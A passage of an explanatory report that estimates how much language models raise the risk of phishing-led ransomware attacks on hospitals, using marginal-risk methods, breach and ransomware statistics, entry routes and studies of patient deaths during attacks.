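# How much language models raise the risk of social engineering attacks on hospitals

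## What is being estimated

Social engineering means getting into a computer system by deceiving a person rather than by breaking software. The attacker persuades someone who already has access to share it, for example by typing a password into a fake page or resetting an account for a stranger on the phone. The most familiar form is phishing, a deceptive message, usually an email, sent to make the recipient click, log in or open a file. In the definition given by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the sender poses as a trustworthy colleague, acquaintance or organisation. The lure is the story in the message that gets the recipient to act.

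The two main kinds of phishing are generic phishing, which sends the same message to many people, and personalised phishing, or spear phishing, which uses facts about one recipient and goes only to that person. Researchers usually score both by click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. Social engineering also includes pretexting, which deceives people through an invented situation or relationship, often over several exchanges, and voice phishing, which is done by telephone.

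Criminals who deceive a hospital employee often want to plant ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's systems until the organisation pays a ransom. To do that, they need a first foothold in the network, called initial access. The term also covers the way they get that foothold. Besides deceiving employees, attackers exploit flaws in software or log in with passwords that other criminals stole earlier.

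Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, and they can write fluently in most major languages. Recent ones also search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of social engineering consists of writing plausibly to strangers, so these models could help attackers target hospitals. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that AI increases the speed, scale and believability of such attacks. It is harder to estimate how many more hospitals lose their systems as a result.

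### From one email to a closed hospital

In a hypothetical attack, a clerk in a hospital's billing office gets an email that seems to come from a supplier she deals with every week. She follows the link and enters her password on a page that looks like the hospital's own, and a criminal now has it. The hospital's multi-factor login also requires a code, but the fake page can pass that on to the real one. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, do not allow this. Starting from her account, the intruder gains access to more systems over the next three weeks until he reaches the servers that hold patient records. One Saturday night he starts the ransomware. By Sunday morning the wards are working on paper, the laboratory cannot send its results, and ambulances are going to other hospitals.

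Ireland's public health service, the HSE, went through something close to this in 2021. The official review traced the attack to a malicious spreadsheet attached to a phishing email, which an employee opened on 18 March, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. Nobody in the health service recognised what several alerts over the following weeks meant. The ransomware went off on 14 May, eight weeks after the employee opened the file, according to The Irish Times' timeline. It encrypted 80% of the data in the service's systems, and many hospitals went back to pen and paper, according to IT World Canada's *How falling for a phishing email led to a crippling ransomware attack*. Full recovery took four months, according to HHS, the US health department.

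Criminals shut down a national health service with an email and an attachment a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An estimate of the risk that language models add therefore cannot count every hospital breached through phishing today, because many of them would have been breached anyway.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that exists with language models minus the risk that would exist without them. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be enormous. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies the idea to open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and examines how much they add to misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The same method works for hospitals, though the comparison is wider, between having language models of any kind and having none.

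The method has six steps, with phishing among the paper's running examples. Applied to hospitals, they come out like this:

1. Identify the threat: who attacks, with what resources and by what method. Here it is criminal groups that want a ransom and get in by deceiving staff. A lone amateur and a state-backed team would need separate treatment.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how often this happens, and how badly it ends, without the models.
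3. Describe the existing defences. Hospitals have spam filters and multi-factor login, and some have staff who ring the supplier back.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do attackers who have the models get past those defences more often than they otherwise would, or try more often?
5. Ask how easily defenders can respond, including with language models of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

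"AI can write phishing emails" is a weak answer at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues ran seven published studies of misuse through the steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six was a 2023 study by Hazell, who had language models write personalised phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, at a few cents each, and never sent them. The threat was clear enough, but Hazell wrote little about how well existing filters stop such messages and nothing about whether the models help anyone get round them. Hazell also did not examine whether writing the emails was already cheap without AI, in which case making it cheaper changes little.

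A reader of the newsletter objected that Hazell had surely shown that models help attackers work at scale. Kapoor replied that the study showed that models help with the content but gave no evidence that the emails would get past spam filters. The reader expected AI-written emails to do at least as well against filters as hand-written ones, since more thought could go into each. The newsletter's writers accepted that such emails might well be more effective but said they had made no claim about it. The dispute was about what anyone had demonstrated by early 2024, and part of it is now out of date because experimenters have since sent AI-written phishing emails to thousands of real inboxes.

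The other part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) describes phishing emails as "just regular emails". The damage comes from the linked page or the attachment. An attacker with a perfect email still has to deliver it, keep the access it brings, and get from a billing clerk's account to the servers that matter. If most attacks fail at one of those later stages, better writing will not cause many more shutdowns.

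### The chain

Putting a number on marginal risk means following an attack from the first message to the harm:

yearly harm = serious attempts × chance that an attempt deceives someone × chance that this leads to a shutdown × harm per shutdown

A serious attempt is one by a group that could carry the attack through to ransomware. This excludes bulk junk mail whose senders would never follow up.

The second term is the chance that an attack succeeds, which is different from the click rate. If an attacker writes to 100 employees, and each independently has a 5% chance of following the link, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Doubling the click rate to 10% raises that chance to almost exactly 100%. If the attacker writes to only one person, though, doubling the click rate doubles the chance of success. The effect of better emails therefore depends on how many people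 the attacker can reach before someone raises the alarm.

The third term covers everything that happens between an employee being deceived and attackers locking the servers. In Ireland this took eight weeks, and the alerts during that time were chances to stop the attack.

Language models can change the first three terms. Easier preparation may lead to more attempts, and more convincing messages may deceive more people. Help with the technical work after entry may let attackers turn a larger share of footholds into shutdowns. Defenders can use the models too, which could lower any of the three terms. The uplift factor, m, is the product of the three changes. It equals the number of successful social engineering attacks with language models divided by the number without them. If models raised the number of attempts by 25%, raised the chance of deceiving someone by 60% and left the third term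 unchanged, m would be 1.25 × 1.6 × 1 = 2. If better filters outweighed attackers' gains, m would be below 1.

Deception is only one way in, so a doubling of successful social engineering does not double the attacks on hospitals. Call the share of hospital attacks that begin by deceiving a person the entry share, s. Set the total number of attacks without language models at 1. Then s of them start with a deceived person and 1 − s start some other way. With language models the first group grows to s × m and the second stays as it was, which makes a new total of 1 − s + s × m. The increase is

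s × (m − 1)

If s = 20% and m = 2, the increase is 0.2 × 1, or 20% more attacks. Estimates of the real value of s differ, partly because they count different things.

The formula assumes that attacks which begin with deception add to other attacks rather than replace them. If a gang that would have exploited a software flaw switches to phishing because phishing has become easier, m rises but the number of hospitals under attack does not, so the formula overstates the rise. The formula also leaves out any help language models give attackers who exploit software flaws, which is a real but separate risk.

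Harm per shutdown is also held fixed, which probably causes an error in the other direction. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine cyberattack models with a similar structure, based on the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per attack. They compared each scenario with a baseline that assumes little or no AI, using estimates from security experts and from language models playing experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the total risk, and no single factor drove the increase. Damage per attack contributed along with the other factors, partly because AI may let attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which is fair given how they were produced.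 The structure of their models is still a good reason to treat the fixed fourth term as a simplifying assumption.

A percentage increase in risk is informative only if the baseline is known. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for cyberattacks, where AI worsens an existing danger, but calls for stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates of AI risk often stay relative because the catastrophes in question are too rare to count. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are common enough to count, so an absolute estimate is feasible.

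### Compared with what

The uplift factor is a ratio, so its size depends on the baseline. AI-written messages can be compared with mass templates, with the work of skilled humans, or with what criminals could already produce using tools such as ready-made templates and translation software. Each comparison gives a different answer, even within one experiment. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written emails drew several times as many clicks as control emails and exactly as many as emails written by human experts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-personalised emails performed much better than generic phishing emails and much worse than personalised emails that people wrote by hand. Either study can therefore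 be quoted selectively to support or dispute the claim that AI is transforming phishing.

A model's effect should be measured against what the same attacker would have done without it. The gain is large for a newcomer who would otherwise have sent a stock template. A ransomware gang that already has a fluent writer gets little improvement in any one message, though it may be able to send many more good ones. Only serious attempts count in the chain, so m depends heavily on which of these attackers is the typical threat to a hospital, and an experiment on click rates cannot determine that.

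AI companies face a similar choice when they assess their own models, and they make it inconsistently. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model as baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second kind, each new model can look safe because it adds little risk beyond the last one, even as total risk keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against a baseline, even where the idea of one is well established, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

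For hospitals, the baseline has to be a world without language models, because patients bear the whole increase in risk, not just the latest model's share. Nobody can observe that world any more. Comparing attack counts before and after 2022 doesn't show what it would look like either, because ransomware gangs, hospital defences and the reporting of attacks also changed over those years for reasons unrelated to AI. The uplift factor has to come from indirect evidence: experiments comparing AI-written and human-written messages, the costs attackers face, and investigators' accounts of real break-ins.

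## How often hospitals are attacked and how attackers get in

Nobody keeps a complete list of ransomware attacks on hospitals. The United States has three partial ones: a database built by researchers at the University of Minnesota (91 attacks in 2021), the health department's register of data breaches (222), and the complaints that victims file with the FBI (148). All three cover health care in general, so anyone who wants a figure for hospitals has to work it out.

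### Counting attacks on health care

The Minnesota database is the most carefully compiled of these. Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, started from a security company's list of data breaches, compiled from news reports, official filings and forums where hackers advertise stolen data. They then searched press releases, letters to patients and local news for evidence that each breach involved ransomware. They found 374 attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021, and the yearly number rose from 43 to 91. All of these happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the database covers attacks made without language models.

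The true number of attacks is higher than 374. Of those 374, 84 do not appear in the health department's register, in some cases perhaps because they exposed fewer than 500 patients' records, or because the victim was unsure whether locked data counts as breached data. An attack on a dental practice that restored its files and told nobody would be missing from both the register and the 374.

US law requires health organisations to report breaches of patient data, and the Department of Health and Human Services publishes every report that affects 500 or more people. The register has no field for ransomware, so Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, searched each case description for ransom demands, locked systems or the names of known gangs. They counted 30 ransomware cases in 2016, 222 in 2021, 165 in 2023 and 61 in the first ten months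 of 2024. The register includes insurers and billing firms as well as providers. When attackers hit a supplier, several of its customers may file separate reports, which probably explains part of the gap between 222 and the Minnesota figure of 91.

The fall after 2021 may partly reflect missed ransomware cases. Jiang and colleagues used the government's own case descriptions for closed cases, but had to search the web for open ones, which were mostly from 2023 and 2024. Those searches would miss a ransomware attack if the victim admitted only to a "cybersecurity incident." Hacking in general did not fall. The American Hospital Association (2025) counted 592 reports of hacked patient data in 2024.

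Health care organisations filed 148 ransomware complaints with the FBI in 2021, 210 in 2022 and 249 in 2023, according to the bureau's *Internet Crime Report* for each year. They filed 238 in 2024 and 460 in 2025, more than any other critical sector that year, according to AHA (2026).

| Year | Neprash and colleagues: attacks on care providers | Jiang and colleagues: ransomware cases in the breach register | FBI: ransomware complaints from health care |
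|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43 | 30 | – |
| 2021 | 91 | 222 | 148 |
| 2022 | – | 204 | 210 |
| 2023 | – | 165 | 249 |
| 2024 | – | 61 (to October) | 238 |
| 2025 | – | – | 460 |

Some reports give fewer than 460 ransomware complaints for the sector in 2025. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* has 278, which is 460 minus the sector's 182 data breaches. But the FBI's totals only add up if all 460 complaints are ransomware. The critical sectors' ransomware complaints come to about 2,100, and adding the 1,400 or more from everyone else gives roughly the national total of 3,611.

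Health care complaints nearly doubled in 2025, and attacks seem likely to have risen too, though perhaps by less. Some of the rise in complaints could have come from victims becoming more willing to report. When the FBI got inside the systems of a ransomware gang called Hive, it found that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. But ransomware complaints from all kinds of victim rose by only 14% in 2025, from 3,156 to 3,611, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), so any change in willingness would have had to happen mainly in health care. It is not possible to tell from the complaints whether language models contributed to the increase.

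There is less data for Europe. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collected 215 publicly reported incidents in the health sectors of the EU and neighbouring countries between January 2021 and March 2023. Ransomware accounted for 54% of them, or about 50 attacks a year. The count includes only incidents that victims or journalists made public, and disclosure rules vary widely between countries, so it does not show that European hospitals are safer than American ones.

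### From health care to hospitals

Of the 374 attacks in the Minnesota database, 82 affected hospitals and 216 affected clinics (one attack can affect both). The number affecting hospitals rose from 13 in 2016 to 23 in 2021.

The number of hospitals hit was about twice the number of attacks on hospitals, presumably because criminals who get into a hospital group's shared network can reach several hospitals at once. McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, matched the same database to a list of 4,531 general hospitals in the US. Attackers hit 163 of them (3.6%) over the six years, an average of about one in 170 each year.

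McGlave and colleagues think that few hospital attacks are missing from the database, because a hospital would have to stay out of the news and also not report the attack to the health department. A small practice could do both much more easily.

The attacked hospitals had average net operating revenue of $361 million, against $222 million for other hospitals. They were more likely to be major trauma centres (24% against 13%) and less likely to be rural (26% against 49%), and their computer systems were about as advanced as those of other hospitals. McGlave and colleagues suggest that gangs may pick hospitals that can pay and can't tolerate delays. If so, many attackers already do some research on their targets, and language models make that research easier.

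A rough estimate for 2025 is 70 to 115 attacks on US hospitals. The low figure assumes that attacks grew from the 23 in the Minnesota database for 2021 as fast as the FBI's health care complaints did. The high figure is a quarter of the FBI's 460 complaints, because hospitals were involved in a quarter of the database's attacks in 2021. The doubts about the jump in FBI complaints apply to both figures, and the high one also assumes that the organisations complaining to the FBI are a similar mix to those in the database.

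Some of those attacks do little damage. Nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on hospitals affected patient care in some way, according to McGlave and colleagues, which would make 50 to 85 disruptive attacks a year. *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025), a survey by the security company Sophos of 292 health care organisations that ransomware gangs had attacked, reports a lower rate of damage. Attackers locked data in only 34% of cases, down from 74% a year earlier, and victims stopped 53% of attacks before any data was locked. Both rates can be right, because an IT manager answering a survey will include attacks that the hospital stopped quietly, and those are unlikely to reach a database built largely from news and official filings.

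Attacks on suppliers need separate treatment because a count of attacks on hospitals leaves them out, even though they can halt work in hospitals that were not attacked themselves. According to the AHA, the vast majority of patient records stolen over the three years to 2024 came from third parties rather than hospitals.

### Ways in

The best-known figures on how attackers get in come from Verizon, an American telecoms company that collects case records from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate cyberattacks. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 1,492 health care incidents, of which 1,438 were breaches. Attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of the breaches, phishing in 14% and stolen or misused passwords in 11%.

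There are several reasons to think that s, the share of attacks that begin by deceiving a person, is higher than 14%.

The three figures add up to only 45% because Verizon's summary lists just the three most common routes. Part of the other 55% must be breaches with no break-in. Insiders were behind 19% of the health care breaches, and staff mistakes are a chronic problem in the sector. Becker's Hospital Review lists the usual mistakes as data sent to the wrong person, lost laptops and badly configured storage. The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, puts employee errors at 11%. The remainder presumably includes less common methods and cases where nobody worked out how the attacker got in. Ransomware attacks don't begin with mistakes like misaddressed letters, so phishing's share of all breaches understates how often ransomware attacks begin with phishing.

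Verizon counts breaches, which it defines as incidents in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. Its count therefore includes data thefts in which nothing was encrypted, and excludes ransomware attacks in which no theft was confirmed. Ransomware featured in 48% of breaches across all industries, but Verizon's summary gives no separate figure for health care.

Stolen passwords are the main reason it is hard to count the attacks that began with social engineering. If a nurse types her password into a fake page in March, and a gang buys it and logs in with it in June, an investigator who finds only the June login will record a stolen password, although the attack began with phishing. Other passwords come from old leaks at unrelated companies, or from malicious software on somebody's home computer, and involve no deception of hospital staff. Verizon's summary does not show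 how much of the 11% came from each source. Telephone attacks make the count harder still. *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector* (Jones, 2026) describes recent cases in which callers talked health care workers into handing over their logins.

The Sophos survey covers only ransomware, so it comes closer to what the formula needs. Health care victims blamed software flaws in 33% of attacks, malicious emails in 22%, stolen passwords in 18% and phishing in 15%. Malicious emails and phishing both count as phishing here, and together they come to 37%. These figures reflect what IT managers believe, and a manager whose organisation never found the cause may be guessing. Some answers also changed a lot in a year, with the share blaming stolen passwords down from 34% in the previous survey.

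Verizon's 14% and Sophos's 37% differ mostly because Verizon doesn't assign 55% of breaches to any of its three named routes. Phishing accounts for 31% of the remaining breaches (14 out of 45).

Verizon and Sophos disagree more seriously about the trend. In Verizon's 2026 data, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into organisations of all kinds, at 31%. In Sophos's *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims across all industries, software flaws fell from 32% to 18% in a year, while malicious emails and phishing together rose from 37% to 50%. The periods overlap heavily, since Verizon's cases run from late 2024 to late 2025 and Sophos's respondents described the year to early 2026. Verizon covers breaches and Sophos covers ransomware attacks, and case files may well differ from managers' recollections, but neither difference obviously explains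 the opposite trends. Any single figure for how attackers get in could therefore be off by ten or fifteen percentage points.

### Break-ins with a known way in

Individual cases show what these categories leave out. The simplest is the attack on Ireland's health service, in which an employee opened a phishing attachment. Any method of counting would class that attack as deception, and better-written emails could plausibly lead to more like it.

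Ascension, one of the largest hospital groups in the US, found ransomware in its systems in May 2024. The following month, it said that someone working at one of its facilities had downloaded a malicious file, believing it to be legitimate. According to a September 2025 letter from Senator Ron Wyden to the Federal Trade Commission, based on what Ascension told his staff, a contractor using an Ascension laptop had clicked on a malicious link in Bing search results in February 2024. Many people had assumed the file came from a phishing email. The attack was still social engineering because it deceived a person, but it involved no message to the contractor that a language model could have written. An experiment on phishing emails would therefore provide little evidence of how much models help with this kind of attack.

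Change Healthcare, a supplier that processes payments and insurance claims for a large part of American medicine, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. The attack disrupted care across the country and cost $2.4 billion to respond to, according to Jiang and colleagues. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress in May 2024 that criminals had used a stolen login on a remote access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, and had started the ransomware nine days later. His testimony did not establish how they got the login, so the attack may or may not have involved deception. With multi-factor authentication, the stolen password alone would not have been enough.

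Multi-factor login does not stop every attack. In Sophos's 2026 survey, 97% of the organisations that blamed stolen passwords had some form of it when they were attacked. Sophos suggests that many had not extended it to every system, and that attackers are finding ways round it.

Some of the worst attacks on hospitals have involved no deception. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a weakness in an outdated version of Windows and disabled 50 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, according to the review article *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. It wasn't aimed at health care. Language models that write better emails would have made no difference to it, but models that find software flaws might matter a great deal in future attacks like it.

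The public often does not yet know how recent attackers got in. Cedar County Memorial, a ten-bed hospital in Missouri, shut down its networks on 14 August 2026 and took two weeks to return to routine operations. A gang calling itself Wallstreet published files that it said came from the hospital. As of mid-September, the hospital had not confirmed that ransomware was involved, and outside experts were still investigating (DysruptionHub, *Ransomware claim follows Missouri hospital IT outage*, 2026). Luminis Health, a Maryland group that serves 1.8 million patients, was attacked on 31 August and may never explain what happened, according to *Here's what Luminis Health won't say about its cyberattack* (Hutzell, 2026). Ireland published a full review, but hospitals that face lawsuits have good reason to say less, so the documented cases are an unusual sample.

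### A range for the entry share

In the formula for the increase in attacks, s × (m − 1), s is the entry share without language models. Most of the figures above come from 2024 or later, when criminals already had these models, and successful use of them would have raised the share.

Suppose there were 100 attacks without language models, 40 of them beginning with deception, and the models made deception succeed 1.5 times as often. The 40 would become 60, the other 60 would stay the same, and the total would rise to 120, an increase of 20%. A survey taken afterwards would find that half of all attacks began with deception. Using that 50% in the formula instead of 40% would overstate the increase as 25%.

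Sophos has asked its question in the same way for several years, so its results can be compared over time. The survey from early 2023 covered the previous twelve months, most of them before ChatGPT was released. It has no separate health care figure for this question, but health care is close to the average. In 2025, malicious emails and phishing accounted for 37% of attacks both in health care and across all industries.

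| Source | Deceptive emails | Deceptive emails plus all stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon 2026, health care breaches, as published | 14% | 25% |
| The same, counting only the three named routes | 31% | 56% |
| Sophos 2025, health care ransomware | 37% | 55% |
| Sophos 2023 survey, all industries | 31% | 60% |
| Sophos 2025 survey, all industries | 37% | 59% |
| Sophos 2026 survey, all industries | 50% | 73% |

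The second column assumes that no stolen password was obtained by deceiving someone, and the third assumes that every one was. The true figures lie somewhere between the two.

The 2023 survey is the best starting point for the middle value of s. Deceptive emails caused 31% of attacks and stolen passwords 29%. If criminals got a third of those passwords by deceiving the owner, s is about 40%. The third is a judgement, since none of these sources measured that share. If the share were half, s would be about 45%.

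The high value is 60%, which counts every stolen password in the 2023 survey as the result of deception. Sophos's own headline figure for 2026 is higher, with 79% of attacks starting with an "identity-based approach", but it includes passwords that attackers guessed by brute force and covers a period when language models were in wide use.

A reasonable low value is 20%. Verizon's figure is 14%, but leaving out the 19% of breaches that involved insiders raises it to about 17%, and some of the stolen passwords must have come from phishing. Even 20% is probably too low, because it assumes that hardly any of the unexplained break-ins began with deception.

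These values exclude attacks that begin with a phone call, except where the victim recorded a stolen password, and cases like Ascension's are counted inconsistently. Both problems are small next to the gap between 20% and 60%. If language models doubled the number of successful deceptions, hospitals would face 20% more attacks at the low value, 40% more at the middle one and 60% more at the high one.

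## What a ransomware attack does to patients

A hospital working on paper is slower and has less information, so doctors may not know, for example, what a patient is allergic to. This doesn't necessarily mean that more patients die. Health economists have often found that American hospitals give patients more treatment than helps them. One study found that patients with acute heart problems got less intensive treatment while senior cardiologists were away at national conferences, and were no more likely to die. Another found that deaths rose sharply in New York hospitals when nurses went on strike. Before 2023, nobody had studied whether deaths rise during ransomware attacks using data from more than one attack.

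### The Medicare study

The main evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), published in an economics journal. The researchers took the hospital attacks of 2016 to 2021 from the Minnesota database, which their own group had built, and linked them to Medicare claims. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. A claim is a bill that shows when the patient arrived and left, and whether they left alive. The study covers only patients whose bills the government pays directly, not those whose Medicare plan comes from a private insurer.

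To measure how much work the hospitals lost, the researchers followed each attacked hospital from five weeks before it discovered the attack to about five weeks after, and compared it with hospitals elsewhere in the same state. They left out other hospitals in the same local market because those take in patients the attacked hospital turns away, which would distort the comparison. Patient volume fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract as posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

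In an earlier draft of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that attacked hospitals treated 26% fewer emergency patients arriving by ambulance in the first week, and that their outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%. The number of clinicians at work did not change, so the losses came from unavailable computer systems rather than a shortage of staff.

Deaths are harder to measure. A hospital under attack sends some patients elsewhere, so the people it admits that week may be healthier or sicker than usual, and its death rate could change for that reason alone. The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in a bed when the hospital discovered the attack. The comparison has three steps:

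1. At the attacked hospital, compare the death rate of patients in a bed on the day of discovery with that of patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and already left. The first group is sicker even in a normal week, because people with long stays are more likely to be in a bed on any given day.
2. Measure the same gap, over the same dates, at control hospitals that were not under attack.
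3. Subtract the second gap from the first. The remainder is the estimated effect of the attack.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two gaps would have been the same without the attack, once the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, illnesses and type of treatment. The assumption is reasonable here because a hospital cannot foresee the day of an attack. Neprash and colleagues also found that none of the hospital characteristics they checked, such as number of admissions or death rate, predicted when in the year the attack would come.

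The comparison uses two control groups. The main one is hospitals in the same state that no gang had attacked, matched to resemble the victims. The second is hospitals that gangs attacked at least five weeks later. These later victims probably have more in common with the earlier ones, but most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, so there were few of them to compare with.

| Version and control group | Admissions | Average death rate | Rise in death rate (percentage points) | 95% interval | Relative rise |
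|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: all other hospitals in the state | 1,719,465 | 3.72% | 0.77 | −0.05 to 1.59 | 21% |
| Draft: hospitals attacked later | 1,847,930 | 3.38% | 1.23 | 0.31 to 2.15 | 36% |
| Published: matched hospitals in the state | 278,301 | 3.74% | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 | 34% |
| Published: hospitals attacked later | 1,438,350 | 3.64% | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 | 38% |

In the published version, an attack raises the chance of dying in hospital from about 3.7% to about 5%, or roughly 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients already in hospital when it began. Based on the standard errors, the true relative rise with the matched controls could be as small as 11% or as large as 57%.

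The result holds up fairly well when the researchers change the method. Without adjustment for patients' characteristics, the rise is 1.18 points instead of 1.27, so it does not depend on how they adjusted for sickness. When they dropped the two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack system, each of which hit many hospitals at once, the rise was 1.15 points compared with the matched controls, though the interval just reaches zero, and 1.26 points compared with the later victims.

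When the draft came out in October 2023, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) noted that peer review was still under way and the results could change. The lower estimate later rose from 21% to 34%. The draft's main control group was every other eligible hospital in the state, while the published paper used only matched ones, which probably explains much of the difference. The estimate based on later victims rose only from 36% to 38%, which offers some reassurance to readers who worry that the researchers moved towards the method that gave the stronger answer.

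As one would expect, the harm was also larger in the most severe attacks and among some groups of patients. In the draft, deaths rose by 36 to 55% in the 31 most severe attacks, where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. Among Black patients, the rise was 62 to 73%. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the subject, reports that patients in intensive care and those with several chronic illnesses also fared worse than average in the published study.

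The draft's result for deaths within 30 days fits less well. These deaths, which include many that happen after a patient has gone home, did not clearly rise. The estimated increase was 0.17 percentage points on a base of 6.24%. If attacks were killing people who would otherwise have recovered, those deaths should also appear in the 30-day figure.

Some of the extra hospital deaths may therefore be of patients who would have died within weeks anyway, at home or in a hospice. An attack could keep dying patients in hospital longer because discharging them takes longer with paper records. But the 30-day estimate is too imprecise to show that this happened. Its interval, about −0.8 to 1.2 points, is wide enough to include the whole rise in hospital deaths that the draft found with the same controls. The best reading is that deaths inside the hospital rose by 34 to 38% and that the attack caused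 most, but perhaps not all, of that rise.

### Hospitals nearby

In the draft, emergency visits across the local market did not fall during an attack, so nearby hospitals must have taken in nearly all the patients who could not go to the attacked hospital. Few hospitals were attacked in those years, but the attacks affected a quarter of local hospital markets.

*Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found the same movement of patients in a smaller set of eight attacks on 15 hospitals. Emergency visits at the attacked hospitals fell by 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, and returned to normal within eight weeks. Visits and admissions at nearby hospitals rose. Abouk and Powell left out one attack that caused no disruption, so their figures may slightly overstate the effect of a typical attack, and they did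 not look at patients' health, according to TechTarget.

*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) is the closest look at how an attack affects neighbouring hospitals. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego group with four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds, which handled about a quarter of the region's hospital stays. The disruption lasted four weeks. The study compared those four weeks with the four weeks before and after at two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different group.

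| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals over four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The number of confirmed strokes more than doubled, but patients with a suspected stroke waited no longer for a brain scan (a median of 18 minutes, compared with 19 before the attack). Staff seem to have protected the most urgent cases, while other people waited longer or gave up waiting. Dameff and colleagues had no control group, and visits after the attack were still higher than before it, so some of the increase may have been seasonal or part of the recovery from the pandemic. Compared with the average of the months before and after the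 attack, daily visits rose by about 10% rather than 15%.

*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham et al., 2024) studied cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals. Among patients whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it. This is the most alarming figure in the literature, but it rests on very few patients. There were only 44 such arrests over all three months, and 4.5% would be one survivor out of 22. The 40% is also unusually high, since only about one in ten Americans survives a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so the month before the attack was probably a lucky one. The attack may well have reduced survival, but there were too few patients to tell by how much.

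There is good reason to expect ransomware attacks to have some effect on patients with heart attacks or cardiac arrests, because small delays matter for them. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a study of American cities on marathon days, when road closures slow ambulances. Medicare patients with these conditions had journeys 4.4 minutes longer on marathon mornings, and more of them died within 30 days.

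Even so, Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Among patients already in a bed there when the attack began, the death rate rose by 0.13 percentage points from a base of 4%, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. In the draft, they also found no rise among patients whom the neighbours admitted in the first week of an attack. These results are compatible with those from San Diego, because the attacked group there was unusually large for its region and a study of admissions would miss people who died in an ambulance or an emergency room. A small rise would also be hard to detect, and it could still mean a fair number of deaths because an attacked hospital can have many neighbours.

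Rural patients have fewer hospitals nearby. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?*, a 2024 study based on the same database and Medicare claims, found that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times farther away for attacked rural hospitals than for urban ones. In the first week, admissions fell by 15% at rural hospitals and 17% at urban ones. Emergency visits fell by 10% at rural hospitals and 19% at urban ones, perhaps because many rural patients had nowhere else to go. The researchers suggest that disruption of the same size does more damage in rural areas, but they measured patient volume and revenue, not deaths. Rural hospitals are less likely to be attacked, so they have little effect on the national average.

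### Why WannaCry shows no rise in deaths

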